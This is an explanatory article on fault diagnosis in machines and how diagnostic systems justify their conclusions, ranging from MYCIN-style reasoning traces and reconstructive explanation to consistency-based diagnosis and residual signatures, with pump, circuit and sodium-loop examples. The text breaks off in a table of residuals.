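# Explaining a Machine Fault Diagnosis to Operators and Maintenance Technicians

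## What a fault-diagnosis system concludes, and who has to act on it

Fault diagnosis uses measurements and other observations to work out what has gone wrong in a machine or industrial plant. A fault-diagnosis system is software that does part of this work. It uses sensor readings, such as vibration, temperature, pressure or motor current, to report on the equipment's condition. Many systems also give a reason for their conclusion, because a person usually has to decide what to do about it, and unnecessary repairs cost money.

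### A pump with rising vibration

Reliable Plant's *Pump Vibration Monitoring at an Electrical Utility*, a case from a maintenance planner at a large American utility, traces one alert from the first reading to the repair. A 500-horsepower vertical pump supplied a power station with cooling water from a river, and staff measured its vibration every month. The vibration rose from a normal 0.257 inches per second in November to 0.468 in February and 0.637 in March.

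Those numbers showed little more than that something had changed. The vibration was greatest at the top of the motor, but this is true of most vertical pumps, so it did not help identify the fault. Resonance could have been the cause, since a machine running near the frequency at which its structure naturally vibrates will shake hard even if nothing is broken. A bump test ruled this out by showing that the natural frequency was well above the pump's running speed of 500 revolutions per minute. The waveform repeated mainly once per turn of the shaft, which fits a worn or unbalanced rotating part. Finally, a sensor held against the exposed shaft measured more than 16 mils (thousandths of an inch) of movement, compared with three to five in earlier measurements.

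The impeller, the bladed wheel that drives the water, was probably at fault, and river debris was the likely cause. The plant already had an outage planned in three weeks, and the recommendation was to pull the pump then. Plant managers were not yet convinced, so the plant brought in divers. The divers found the pit surprisingly clean, which weakened the debris theory somewhat, but they also saw that the impeller was out of place and its tips were damaged, so the plant scheduled the repair. The pump turned out to have a worn wear ring, bent blade tips and a bent shaft.

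### Fault, symptom, diagnosis

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a list that Isermann and Ballé published in 1997 and that the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) keeps online. IFAC's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* defines a fault as an unacceptable deviation in some property of the system, and a failure as the permanent loss of a required function. In maintenance terms, a fault is a defect in a component, sensor or actuator (a part, such as a valve drive, that carries out a command) that makes the equipment behave abnormally. A symptom is an observation that differs from what a healthy machine would show. The bent shaft was a fault and the March reading was a symptom. A diagnosis states which fault or faults account for the symptoms.

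That definition includes sensors because a reading can rise when the process changes, when the instrument is faulty, or when data is corrupted on its way to the screen. A technician who opens a pump because of a faulty sensor will find nothing wrong with the pump. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) describes a monitoring system whose detectors must distinguish among these three causes.

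The first stage of diagnosis is detection, which establishes that something is wrong. Isolation then finds which part is responsible, and identification determines the kind of fault and its severity. Sources differ on where isolation ends and identification begins. IFAC includes the kind of fault in isolation and limits identification to the fault's size and change over time, whereas *Fault Diagnosis in Information-Poor Systems* includes type, magnitude and cause in identification. In the pump case, the monthly trend was enough to detect the fault, but isolating it required the bump test, the waveform and eventually a diver.

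Isolation is often the hard part. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) points out that different faults can produce similar symptoms. Isolation can also be incomplete. Baker Hughes, which sells vibration analysis, describes a machine whose readings showed damage at the bottom of one of two bearings, but not which one. The customer replaced both at a planned stop three weeks later. One had a damaged outer race (the fixed ring in which the balls run) and the other had no visible damage. Total vibration fell from 2.0 to 0.7 millimetres per second, so the diagnosis was good enough to fix the machine, although it also led the customer to replace a sound bearing.

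### How systems reach a diagnosis

Five families of system recur in the literature.

- **Rules written by experts** tie a combination of conditions to likely causes. One rule in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test set for language models, applies when an air handling unit in a building has run for two hours with its outside-air damper less than 15 per cent open, among other conditions.
- **Models of the healthy machine** predict what each sensor ought to read. The difference between the measured and the predicted value is the residual, and a large residual is a sign of a fault.
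- **Statistical monitoring** compares current readings with the range of past ones, without a physical account of the machine.
- **Trained classifiers** are programs that engineers fit to past examples with labels such as "healthy" or "fouled", and that then assign one of those labels to new readings.
- **Language models**, the technology behind chatbots, either choose the diagnosis themselves or put another program's diagnosis into words.

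The families differ in how far through the stages they get. Isermann, arguing for models of the process in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, notes that checking a reading against a limit usually does not allow a diagnosis. Even detection depends heavily on the chosen limit. In *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* (2025), the field engineers' fixed vibration limit of 5.0 millimetres per second flagged no readings, while a statistical limit of 1.64 flagged 37. However, the lower limit was the 95th percentile of the same data, so it would flag about one reading in twenty even on a healthy pump.

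A system can also miss one fault while catching another. In *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*, Walker, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder, a program that compresses readings and then reconstructs them, on data from the cooling-water pumps of the Salem nuclear plant. They used only data from healthy operation, so that a poor reconstruction would indicate an abnormal state. The autoencoder had moderate success detecting fouling, the build-up of grass and debris that blocks the water's path to the condenser. It missed every fault in the diffuser, the part of the pump that guides water out of the impeller.

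Language models are hard to assign to one family because they often work from another system's output. The prompts in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) give the model a specialist classifier's label, note that the label is not itself physical evidence, and ask for a single diagnosis. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, the detectors make the diagnosis and the language model only explains it.

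### Who receives the diagnosis

The operator runs the equipment and decides whether to carry on, reduce the load or shut down. At Salem, that decision directly affects how much electricity the plant sells. Each of the plant's two units has six circulating pumps, and a unit must cut its output if it loses some of them and shut down if it loses more than half (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*).

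The technician inspects, tests and repairs. "The pump is faulty" is only a small part of what the technician needs to know to choose which cover to open, what to measure first, and whether to replace a part or put it back. A reliability engineer, who watches many machines and rarely touches any of them, decides whether an alert warrants a work order (the document that authorises and records a job) and how soon. Others get involved when a lot of money is at stake, as the managers did in the pump case. Pashami and colleagues suggest that maintenance engineers may need an explanation tied to the installation's technical drawings, managers one in terms of costs and savings, and company lawyers one that addresses liability.

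VIPER, the software that Walker and colleagues built for the Salem pumps, runs three trained classifiers and counts their outputs as votes. In one of four test cases in the 2024 report, two classifiers diagnosed a diffuser fault and the third diagnosed fouling. An engineer who opened the plots would have found evidence for both. The temperature difference across the water circuit was abnormally high, which can indicate fouling, but a bearing temperature was in a range where past diffuser faults had clustered. The majority was right in that case. In another, two classifiers missed real fouling and outvoted the third, which had detected it. Four selected cases cannot show how often the majority is wrong, but they do show that an engineer still had to check the evidence behind the vote.

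### What a mistake costs

A person can accept a wrong diagnosis (overreliance) or reject a right one (underreliance). These errors rarely cost the same, and the cost of each also depends on what the diagnosis was. Walker and colleagues illustrate decisions about fouling with invented costs: 100 for maintenance in response to a warning, 500 for precautionary maintenance without one, 1,000 for recovery from fouling that nobody dealt with, and 10 for leaving a healthy pump alone. Their figures give the following costs, grouped by what the person does with the diagnosis.

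| System's diagnosis | True condition | Cost if the person accepts | Cost if the person rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouled | Fouled | 100 | 1,000 |
| Fouled | Healthy | 100 | 10 |
| Healthy | Healthy | 10 | 500 |
| Healthy | Fouled | 1,000 | 500 |

Accepting a false report of fouling and accepting a false all-clear are both overreliance, but the first wastes 90 and the second wastes 500. Dismissing a correct warning wastes 900, the most of any mistake in the table.

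*SCANIA Component X dataset* (Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) presents public data from the truck maker Scania, which set the cost of an unnecessary workshop check at 7 to 10 and the cost of a missed failure at up to 500. If an unnecessary check costs 10, a missed failure costs 500 and a justified check costs nothing extra, a check is worth making once the chance of failure passes about 2 per cent. Most of the trucks an operator calls in on that basis will be healthy, but calling them in will still have been the right decision. Researchers who use the data therefore compete on cost, and *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) reports lower costs than earlier methods.

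*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) instructs its language model to treat a false alarm as worse than a missed fault, but also warns it that waiting too long over certain faults can end in a breakdown. Repeated false alerts cause further problems in daily maintenance work, beyond the price of each inspection.

A diagnosis that identifies the wrong part can incur both kinds of cost at once. Pashami and colleagues observe that the workshop replaces a healthy component and the failure it meant to prevent still happens. The mistake can also end up in the training data for the next classifier, because the Scania dataset counts any component that a workshop changed or repaired as failed, even if it was healthy and replaced by mistake.

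### Reasons about the system and reasons about the machine

The reason given for a diagnosis may describe how the system reached it, or it may help a person check whether it is right. Suppose a system diagnoses damage to the outer race of a bearing. It could give an attribution, which provides information about the system by scoring how much each part of the vibration signal contributed to its output. It could also report that the signal contains impacts at the frequency that an outer-race defect would produce, given the bearing's dimensions and the shaft's speed. This second reason is about the bearing itself, and a technician with a vibration analyser can check it by looking for those impacts.

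An explanation is *faithful* if it states the reasons the system used. It is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the diagnosis is right. Both terms come from research on language software. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes a separate program, trained on explanations that people wrote, that produces text to accompany a model's decisions. The text may be plausible, but nothing ensures that it is faithful to how the model decided. Faithfulness is hard to establish because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

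An explanation is *checkable* if it names evidence that a person can inspect independently and that would look different if the diagnosis were wrong. This is close to what Fok and Weld call verification in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation, and that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to that purpose, though useful to someone debugging the system. They treat verification as a matter of degree. None of the studies they tabulate concerns machine maintenance, so their argument applies there only by analogy.

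An explanation can help a technician check a diagnosis even if it does not describe how the program reached it. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a bearing classifier that also estimates the fault frequency, which can be compared with the value calculated from the bearing's geometry and the shaft speed. The program does not derive its label from that estimate; both come from a shared internal summary of the signal. Even so, labels were more often wrong when the gap between the two frequencies was large. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation of wrong labels from right ones and 0.5 is chance, the gap scored 0.970 and 0.871 on two public datasets. The classifier's own confidence scored higher, at 0.983 and 0.969, but the gap still helped to find errors among high-confidence labels. Because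 the estimated frequency also comes from the network, a technician who wants an independent check still has to measure the vibration and look for the fault frequency in it.

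## Explanations that retrace the system's reasoning

A program built from experts' rules is easier to explain faithfully than most because it applies its rules one at a time and can record the ones it used. It can print this record, called a reasoning trace, on request. Much of what researchers know about the strengths and faults of reasoning traces comes from medical programs of the 1970s and 1980s, whose methods commercial tools then copied for other fields.

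### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN was a program that identified the bacteria causing a patient's infection and recommended drugs. Each of its rules connected one or more conditions to a conclusion and included a number for how strongly the conditions supported that conclusion. For example, one rule assigned a strength of 0.8 to the conclusion that an organism was *Neisseria* if a laboratory stain was negative and the cells were round.

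The program worked backwards from a goal, a method known as backward chaining. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could settle the identity and checked their conditions. If it did not know whether a condition held, finding out became a new goal, and the program either tried further rules or asked the user. As it worked, it built a history tree, as Scott, Clancey and colleagues call it in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. The tree placed each new goal below the rule that required it and recorded whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why.

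Whenever MYCIN asked a question, the user could type WHY. The program then climbed one level of the tree and showed the goal behind the question and the rule that connected the two. It listed the conditions it had already established separately from those still open. A second WHY climbed another level. In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The first WHY showed that the answer would help determine the organism's category, and the second showed that the category would help determine its identity.

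The HOW command traced the reasoning down the tree. The user picked something the program had established, and the program listed the rules that had led to it. When the user asked how MYCIN knew the result of the stain, it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the user had answered.

MYCIN could also use the same record to give a contrastive explanation of why it had not reached some other conclusion. It found the rules that would have led to that conclusion and reported what had blocked them. In a session in Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, a rule about steroids had failed because the program had already concluded that the patient was not taking any.

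### Four rules for a pump

Rules about equipment chain in the same way. The four below are invented, with the power station's river-water pump as their model.

- Rule 1: if a rotating part is worn or unbalanced, a sensor can reach the shaft, and the shaft moves more than 10 mils, then the impeller is damaged.
- Rule 2: if the vibration repeats mainly once per turn of the shaft, and the pump is not in resonance, then a rotating part is worn or unbalanced.
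- Rule 3: if the pump's natural frequency is well above its running speed, then the pump is not in resonance.
- Rule 4: if part of the shaft is exposed, then a sensor can reach the shaft.

The goal is to find out whether the impeller is damaged. Only Rule 1 can determine this, and its first condition is unknown, so the program tries Rule 2 and prompts the technician for the vibration pattern. It then needs information about resonance, so it tries Rule 3, which leads to a question about the natural frequency.

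A technician who types WHY at this point sees Rule 3, which uses the answer to determine whether the pump is in resonance. A second WHY shows Rule 2, with the vibration pattern already established, and a third shows Rule 1, which concerns the impeller. Once the technician has answered, the program uses Rule 4 to find out whether a sensor can reach the shaft, then asks how far the shaft moves. Given an answer of 16 mils, it diagnoses a damaged impeller. Typing HOW then traces the diagnosis back through Rules 1, 2 and 3 to the technician's answer about the natural frequency.

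This trace is faithful because it consists of the rules the program applied. Every branch ends in an observation that a technician can check, for example by repeating the bump test if they doubt the natural frequency. The connections between the observations and the conclusions are harder to check, because the trace doesn't explain why resonance matters or why the limit is 10 mils rather than 6.

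### Trace, strategy and cause

Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, divides explanations of a program's reasoning into three categories and illustrates them with a program that identifies a clogged fuel filter as the cause of a dead car engine.

A *reasoning trace* gives the steps the system followed. For example, the driver reported that the engine spluttered, and a rule connects spluttering with the filter. A *strategic* explanation gives the plan behind the steps. The program had three engine subsystems to check, and it started with the fuel system because the symptoms pointed there. A *deep* explanation describes how the car works. A clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor, so the engine fails.

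A program needs only its rules to produce a trace. To give a strategic explanation, it also needs an explicit description of its own plan, and to give a deep one, it needs a causal model of the car. The deep explanation gives a mechanic something new to test, such as whether petrol reaches the carburettor. However, a program could print such an explanation without having used a causal model to find the fault.

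### What traces left out

Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, tried to use its rules to teach medical students. He assumed that rules good enough for diagnosis would be good enough for teaching, and was surprised by how little the explanations helped the students.

The best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but MYCIN had no record of this, so a user could not learn it by typing WHY. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that the rule puzzled him within months of joining the project in 1975, and that he wrote an essay on why it was so hard to understand. When he and his colleagues asked doctors to justify rules that they believed and followed, the doctors often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively.

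The order of MYCIN's questions could also mislead. The program tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule had been entered first. If a pump program worked the same way and asked about resonance first, a technician could easily assume that resonance was the most likely cause.

Some rules have little to do with the subject. Southwick points out that most expert systems contain such rules for bookkeeping, for efficiency or to screen out pointless questions, and that these appear in the trace with the rest. Rule 4 in the pump example, for instance, only stops the program from asking for a measurement that nobody can take, yet HOW lists it among the grounds for the diagnosis.

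Clancey reproduces an even odder chain from MYCIN. The program asked whether a patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences. Repeated WHYs showed that MYCIN would conclude from a "no" that the patient was not immunosuppressed, and therefore was not taking steroids. Steroids weaken the immune system, so the chain runs from effect back to cause. In practice, it spared the user a separate question about steroids.

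Finally, every reader got the same explanation, whether a beginner or the system's designer. Long chains of rules made this worse, and Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, note how hard it was to get a coherent argument from them. Researchers tried trimming the trace. According to Southwick, the program TEIRESIAS let users hide the rules with the highest certainty, on the theory that these were common knowledge, and another program, BLAH, cut off everything below a chosen depth. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) built a prototype that took account of how complex and important each piece of knowledge was, and fitted the explanation to the user.

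Shortening an explanation by cutting its most certain rules would be risky in maintenance. Rule 3 is almost a definition, so it would be among the first cut, and the technician would no longer see that the diagnosis depends on the natural frequency.

### Recording the strategy and the justification

Trimming removes material, whereas Clancey's criticism was that the material was missing. Two later programs set out to supply it.

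Clancey reworked MYCIN into NEOMYCIN for teaching. NEOMYCIN kept its diagnostic strategy separate from its medical knowledge, as tasks and "metarules" for carrying them out. Because the program followed this strategy explicitly, it could also explain the strategy to users. If a user asked why it mattered whether a patient had recently been in hospital, the program answered that it was rounding out its diagnostic information by looking into the patient's medical history. A pump program with the same design could explain that it asks about resonance because it rules out causes outside the rotating parts before it considers any single part. That would explain the order of its questions, but not why resonance causes vibration.

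XPLAIN supplied the missing justifications. Swartout developed it for the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that adjusted doses of a heart drug. Swartout had a second program write the advisor and record why it wrote each part, instead of the usual method of writing a note beside each rule.

As Southwick describes it, the method starts with two bodies of knowledge. The *domain model* holds facts and causal relationships. The *domain principles* are methods, each consisting of a goal, a rationale that ties it to facts in the domain model, and a prototype procedure. The program-writer takes a top-level goal, finds a principle that achieves it, and breaks it down into smaller goals until it reaches steps that a computer can execute. It saves the whole breakdown so that, when the finished advisor runs, the explainer can trace any step back to the principle and the facts that produced it.

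Suppose the domain model for the pump contains the fact that resonance raises vibration even when no part is damaged, and one of the principles is to rule out every other cause of a symptom before concluding that a part is faulty. The program-writer combines the two to produce the resonance condition in Rule 2, which is the rule's second condition. If a technician later asks why that condition exists, the system gives the fact and the principle. This answer is faithful because the program-writer derived the condition from them. XPLAIN could also leave out steps that only the computer needed, because its designers marked which kinds of user should see each step.

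Getting better explanations this way took a lot of work, because developers had to write down the causal knowledge before the program could be built. The approach also didn't help the many systems already in use. Commercial tools for building expert systems mostly kept minor variations on WHY and HOW. Southwick explains that these tools had no way to capture the extra knowledge. In 2004, Lacave and Díez judged that most expert systems still gave worse explanations than MYCIN had.

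Clancey (1993) regarded a recorded justification as a design rationale written after the fact, which helps people interpret and improve a rule but does not prove it right. In the 1970s, he and his colleagues had thought of it as objective documentation of why the rule is correct.

### Reconstructive explanation

XPLAIN adds information to the record of the program's reasoning but still bases its explanations on that reasoning. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, let explanations depart further from it. They argued that existing explanations were little more than traces of detailed steps, and so suited the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it. A good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information that supports the result. They therefore treated explanation as a separate problem, to be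 solved after the diagnosis.

Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, calls the steps the program took the *line of reasoning* and the argument the user receives the *line of explanation*. In a trace, everything in the explanation comes from the line of reasoning, though the explanation may omit some steps. In a reconstruction, a second process takes elements of the line of reasoning and looks for plausible connections between them, which may differ from those the program used.

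Wick justifies this on the grounds that human experts do the same. After solving a problem, an expert often forgets many of the details. When asked to explain, the expert combines a partial memory with related knowledge, such as textbook material. Wick suggests that this freedom may be part of why human explanations are good. However, an expert who rebuilds an argument this way may give reasons that had no influence on the decision.

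Lacave and Díez describe the stages of Wick and Thompson's system, REX. After the expert system reaches its conclusion, it passes on a set of clues about its reasoning, and a filter selects which ones reach the explainer. The explainer then searches its own knowledge for concepts that justify those clues, and a last module turns the result into English. The explainer's knowledge resembles a textbook. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a review of the field, describes it as a collection of relationships between cues (things someone has observed), hypotheses and goals.

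In the review's example, a concrete dam has too much uplift pressure, the upward push of water beneath the structure. The explanation is that damage to the drainage pipes (the cue) is a sign that soil erosion under the dam (the hypothesis) is causing the pressure. An engineer can follow this without seeing any of the expert system's rules, and the system may have reached the same conclusion by a different and much longer line of reasoning.

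It is less clear whether an engineer could use the explanation to check the diagnosis. Inspecting the pipes would confirm that they are broken, but drains under a dam relieve water pressure, so broken pipes could raise the pressure without any erosion. The pipes would look the same whether the diagnosis was right or wrong, so the explanation would need to include further evidence that an engineer could check, such as soil in the drainage water.

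REX lets its users set how closely an explanation must follow the trace of the program's reasoning. An engineer who is debugging the system can use a tight setting, while somebody who only wants to understand the result can use a loose one.

### The dispute over fidelity

In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) list fidelity as the first requirement. Drawing on Swartout's work, they held that people can trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning. The explainer must therefore build its text from the same knowledge the system uses to solve problems.

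They mainly criticized text that a programmer writes in advance. If a programmer attaches a message to the pump diagnosis giving 10 mils as the limit for shaft movement, and a colleague later raises the limit in Rule 1 to 14, the message becomes false and nothing in the program will reveal the error. A trace cannot go out of date in this way because it prints the rule itself.

An explanation can be faithful in this sense without reciting every step. Moore and Paris also wanted explanations that sound natural, suit the user's knowledge and allow follow-up questions, and their system planned its text with those aims. Both sides therefore accept selecting and reordering steps, but they disagree about whether an explanation may contain reasons that the system did not use.

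Wick suggests that if a program's strategy is too complicated for a particular user, the explainer could substitute a second, more understandable one. This frees engineers to choose the best method of diagnosis, even if it is hard to follow. However, the user may then be judging an argument that the program didn't use to reach its diagnosis.

In *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, Kühn and Birk (1993) ask whether an explanation that ignores the system's own reasoning deceives the user. Their tool, RIETO, explains plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe without using the planner's trace. They concede that developers need a trace to check whether the program works correctly, but argue that a machinist wants to know how good the plan is, meaning how far it is from the best one. Because RIETO does not rely on the planner's reasoning, its explanations can criticise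 the plan as well as defend it.

If a user asks why the plan sets a certain cutting speed, RIETO looks for recommendations about cutting speed that apply to the job. If none of them fits the planned value, it reports that it cannot justify the value and lists the recommendations that favour another. A user can also propose a different speed and see the arguments for and against each. Kühn and Birk think it reasonable to assume that the explainer's preferred solution will be better than the planner's, since the explainer can apply all the relevant knowledge to one detail, but they do not present this as a result.

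### Two wrong diagnoses

The pump rules can fail in two ways that show how these positions differ. In the first, the program is given a false observation. The pump's mounting has loosened since the last bump test, lowering the natural frequency to the running speed. The pump is in resonance, and the impeller is undamaged. The technician enters the old test result, and the program diagnoses a damaged impeller.

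The trace contains Rule 3 and the technician's answer about the natural frequency. A reader can see that the diagnosis depends on that answer, notice how old the resonance test is, and repeat it. Southwick wanted explanations to let people refute a conclusion in this way. With a loose reconstruction, the technician might read that heavy shaft movement once per turn is a sign of a damaged impeller, and that river debris often causes the damage. Both claims are true of pumps in general, but the reconstruction omits the resonance test, so the technician has no prompt to repeat it. The demand for fidelity is right in this case, and REX would avoid the error only on a setting strict enough to keep the test.

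In the second case, the observations are correct and a rule is wrong. The shaft is bent and the impeller is sound. A bent shaft can also cause vibration once per turn and a large movement at the exposed end, but whoever wrote Rule 1 did not think of it. The trace repeats this mistake. Because the trace shows the rule, an experienced technician might object to it, but a beginner would find every condition satisfied. XPLAIN would do no better if its domain model also lacked bent shafts.

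An explainer with broader knowledge than the diagnostic program could catch this error if its designers let it contradict the diagnosis. One that searches only for support will find some, because damaged impellers do produce these readings. When a user asks "Why?", even RIETO favors recommendations that agree with the given solution, a bias that Kühn and Birk acknowledge, and it reports opposing ones only if it finds no support. With a pump version of the tool, a technician who asked "Why the impeller?" would get a plausible argument for the wrong part. The technician would learn that the readings fit a bent shaft equally well only by thinking to ask "Why not the shaft?"

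## Explanations drawn from a model of the machine

The pump program had no rule about bent shafts, so its trace could only identify the impeller as the cause. A program that has a model of the healthy machine depends less on such rules. Suppose the model predicts that the exposed end of the shaft will move at most five mils if the impeller is sound, the shaft is straight and the mounting is firm, but the sensor measures 16. At least one of those three conditions must be false, so the shaft is a possible cause even though nobody has described how a bent shaft behaves.

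Researchers call this consistency-based diagnosis, and two papers in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* set out its theory. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, stated it in logic and contrasted it with programs that codify experts' experience, such as MYCIN. De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, described a working program, the General Diagnostic Engine, which they tried on digital circuits. The approach is still in use. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) adopts Reiter's definition and notes that such methods do not need a model of each potential fault.

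### Conflict sets and hitting sets

Reiter starts from three things:

- **The system description** is a set of logical sentences about how the parts connect and how each behaves unless it is abnormal. One of Reiter's examples is that an adult's heart, unless abnormal, beats 70 to 90 times a minute.
- **The components** are the parts that could be faulty.
- **The observations** are the measured facts.

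There is something to diagnose when the observations contradict the description on the assumption that every component is normal. With SD for the description, OBS for the observations and AB(c) for "component c is abnormal", the contradiction is that

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c₁), …, ¬AB(cₙ)}

is inconsistent. A *conflict set* is any group of components that cannot all be normal, given the description and the observations. A *diagnosis* is a minimal group of components that removes the contradiction if the program assumes that they are abnormal and the rest are normal. "Minimal" means that no member can be left out. Without that condition, a program could nearly always answer that everything is broken.

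Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal *hitting sets*, where a hitting set is a set that shares at least one member with every conflict set. Every conflict set contains at least one faulty component, so a diagnosis that accounts for all of them must include a component from each.

Another of Reiter's results matters more for explanation. If all the components outside a diagnosis are normal, it follows logically that every component inside it is abnormal. A program can therefore state its diagnosis with the assumption behind it, in the form "If these other parts are sound, this one must be faulty."

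### Three multipliers and two adders

The standard example is a circuit that de Kleer and Williams worked through in full. It has five inputs, A to E, and two outputs, F and G. Multiplier M1 multiplies A by C, M2 multiplies B by D, and M3 multiplies C by E. Adder A1 adds the results of M1 and M2 to give F, and adder A2 adds the results of M2 and M3 to give G. The inputs are 3, 2, 2, 3 and 3, so each multiplier should produce 6 and both outputs should be 12. The measured outputs are F = 10 and G = 12. Nobody has measured the values between the multipliers and the adders.

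The first conflict follows directly from the wrong output, and it can be stated as a reason for the diagnosis: "M1, M2 and A1 cannot all be working, because F would then be 6 + 6 = 12, and it is 10."

The second conflict takes more steps and depends on G, the output that looks right. Suppose M1 and A1 work. M1 then supplies 6, and since F is 10, A1's other input must be 4. That input comes from M2, which also feeds A2. If M3 works, it supplies 6, and if A2 works, G should be 4 + 6 = 10. But G is 12. The explanation reads, "M1, M3, A1 and A2 cannot all be working, because G would then be 10 when F is 10, and G is 12." M2 is not part of this conflict because its output is calculated from F, without assuming that M2 works.

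The minimal conflicts are therefore {M1, M2, A1} and {M1, M3, A1, A2}. M1 and A1 both belong to each conflict, so either one alone is a diagnosis. M2 belongs only to the first, so it must be combined with a component from the second. Combining it with M1 or A1 would be redundant, so the remaining minimal diagnoses are {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}.

| Diagnosis | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| A1 | A1 added 6 and 6 and produced 10 |
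| M1 | M1 produced 4 instead of 6 |
| M2 and M3 | M2 produced 4 and M3 produced 8, and the errors cancelled at G |
| M2 and A2 | M2 produced 4, and A2 added 4 and 6 and produced 12 |

The program derives its diagnoses from the conflicts, so these reasons are faithful, and a technician can check them by hand. A technician can also use them to answer contrastive questions, such as why the fault is not in M2 alone. A faulty M2 would have lowered G as well.

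All four diagnoses are consistent with the measurements, but probability can partly rank them. If each part fails independently one time in a hundred, a given single fault is about a hundred times as likely as a given pair. A1 and M1 are still equally likely, and only measuring the value between them can distinguish the two. Until someone does, the evidence doesn't justify an explanation that names only A1.

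The conflicts also don't show what is wrong with A1. In the basic theory, a faulty component may do anything. Reiter allows the description to include known ways of failing, for instance that a faulty resistor is either open or shorted. This can narrow the diagnosis greatly. If a broken multiplier always produced zero, a fault in either M1 or M2 would make F equal 6, which would rule out three of the four diagnoses and leave only A1. But if a multiplier can fail in some other way, the program will use a valid argument from a false premise to diagnose a fault in a sound adder, an error similar to the one with the bent shaft.

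### Redundancy relations and fault signatures

Control engineers reached much the same reasoning through equations. An *analytical redundancy relation* is an equation among known quantities, such as sensor readings, that holds as long as the parts behind it are healthy. Here the residual is the difference between its two sides. The circuit has three such relations:

- F = A×C + B×D, which depends on M1, M2 and A1
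- G = B×D + C×E, which depends on M2, M3 and A2
- F − G = A×C − C×E, which depends on M1, M3, A1 and A2

The residuals are −2, 0 and −2, and the components involved in each non-zero residual form one of the two conflict sets. An engineer can work out the relations before the machine runs and list which residuals each fault would make non-zero, a pattern called the fault signature.

| Fault | Residual for F | Residual for G | Residual for F − G |
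|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Non-zero | Zero | Non-zero |
| M2 | Non-zero | Non-zero | Zero |
| M3 | Zero | Non-zero | Non-zero |
| A1 | Non-zero | Zero | Non-zero |
| A2 | Zero | Non-zero | Non-zero |

The observed pattern matches M1 and A1. Signature matching excludes the diagnoses with two faults because it treats the zero residual for G as proof that M2, M3 and A2 are sound. This assumption, which engineers call exoneration, does not appear in the table. It ignores the possibility that two errors cancelled, which the diagnosis of M2 and M3 requires. *BRIDGE*, which compares the two traditions using this same circuit, shows that they give the same results when they share the same assumptions.

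Ruling out a part because its output is normal is safer in some machines than in others. Roos (1993), in *Efficient Model Based Diagnosis*, argues that two faults seldom cancel exactly when an output can take many values, as a temperature can, but that this does not hold for digital circuits. A single fault can also leave an output normal. In one of Roos's examples, two generators supply a motor through a diode bridge, which delivers power if either generator can provide it. Normal voltage after the bridge suggests that the bridge is working but does not rule out a fault in either generator. An explanation that rules out a part because its output is normal should therefore include the reason a fault in that part would have made the output abnormal.

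### A biased thermocouple in a sodium loop

*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) applied signatures to real equipment at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The diagnostic program, PRO-AID, monitored the purification loop of a test facility that circulates liquid sodium. The loop cools a small stream of sodium to just above its freezing point so that impurities drop out and a steel mesh catches them. A heat exchanger called the economizer uses the cold, purified sodium going out to pre-cool the hot sodium coming in.

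Thermocouples on the outside of the pipes indirectly measure the sodium temperature inside the economizer. PRO-AID combines their readings with heat-balance and heat-transfer equations. It also calculates *virtual sensors*, which are values for quantities that no instrument measures, derived from conservation laws and the remaining readings. A virtual sensor can stand in for a real one, so the program can test the same heat-transfer relation several times, leaving out a different thermocouple each time.

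About 500 seconds into the experiment, the facility's operators added 10 °C to the output of TC 117, the thermocouple at the economizer's hot-side outlet. Roughly a minute later, residuals r1, r2, r3, r5 and r6 became active. The delay came from a statistical test that stops ordinary measurement noise from activating a residual. PRO-AID matched the pattern of active residuals to a single diagnosis, a faulty TC 117.

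The real sensors behind each active residual show how much the pattern narrows the search. FT 103 is a flow meter, and the others are thermocouples.

| Residual | FT 103 | TC 114 | TC 116 | TC 117 | TC 119 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1, heat balance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| r2, heat transfer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| r3, heat transfer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
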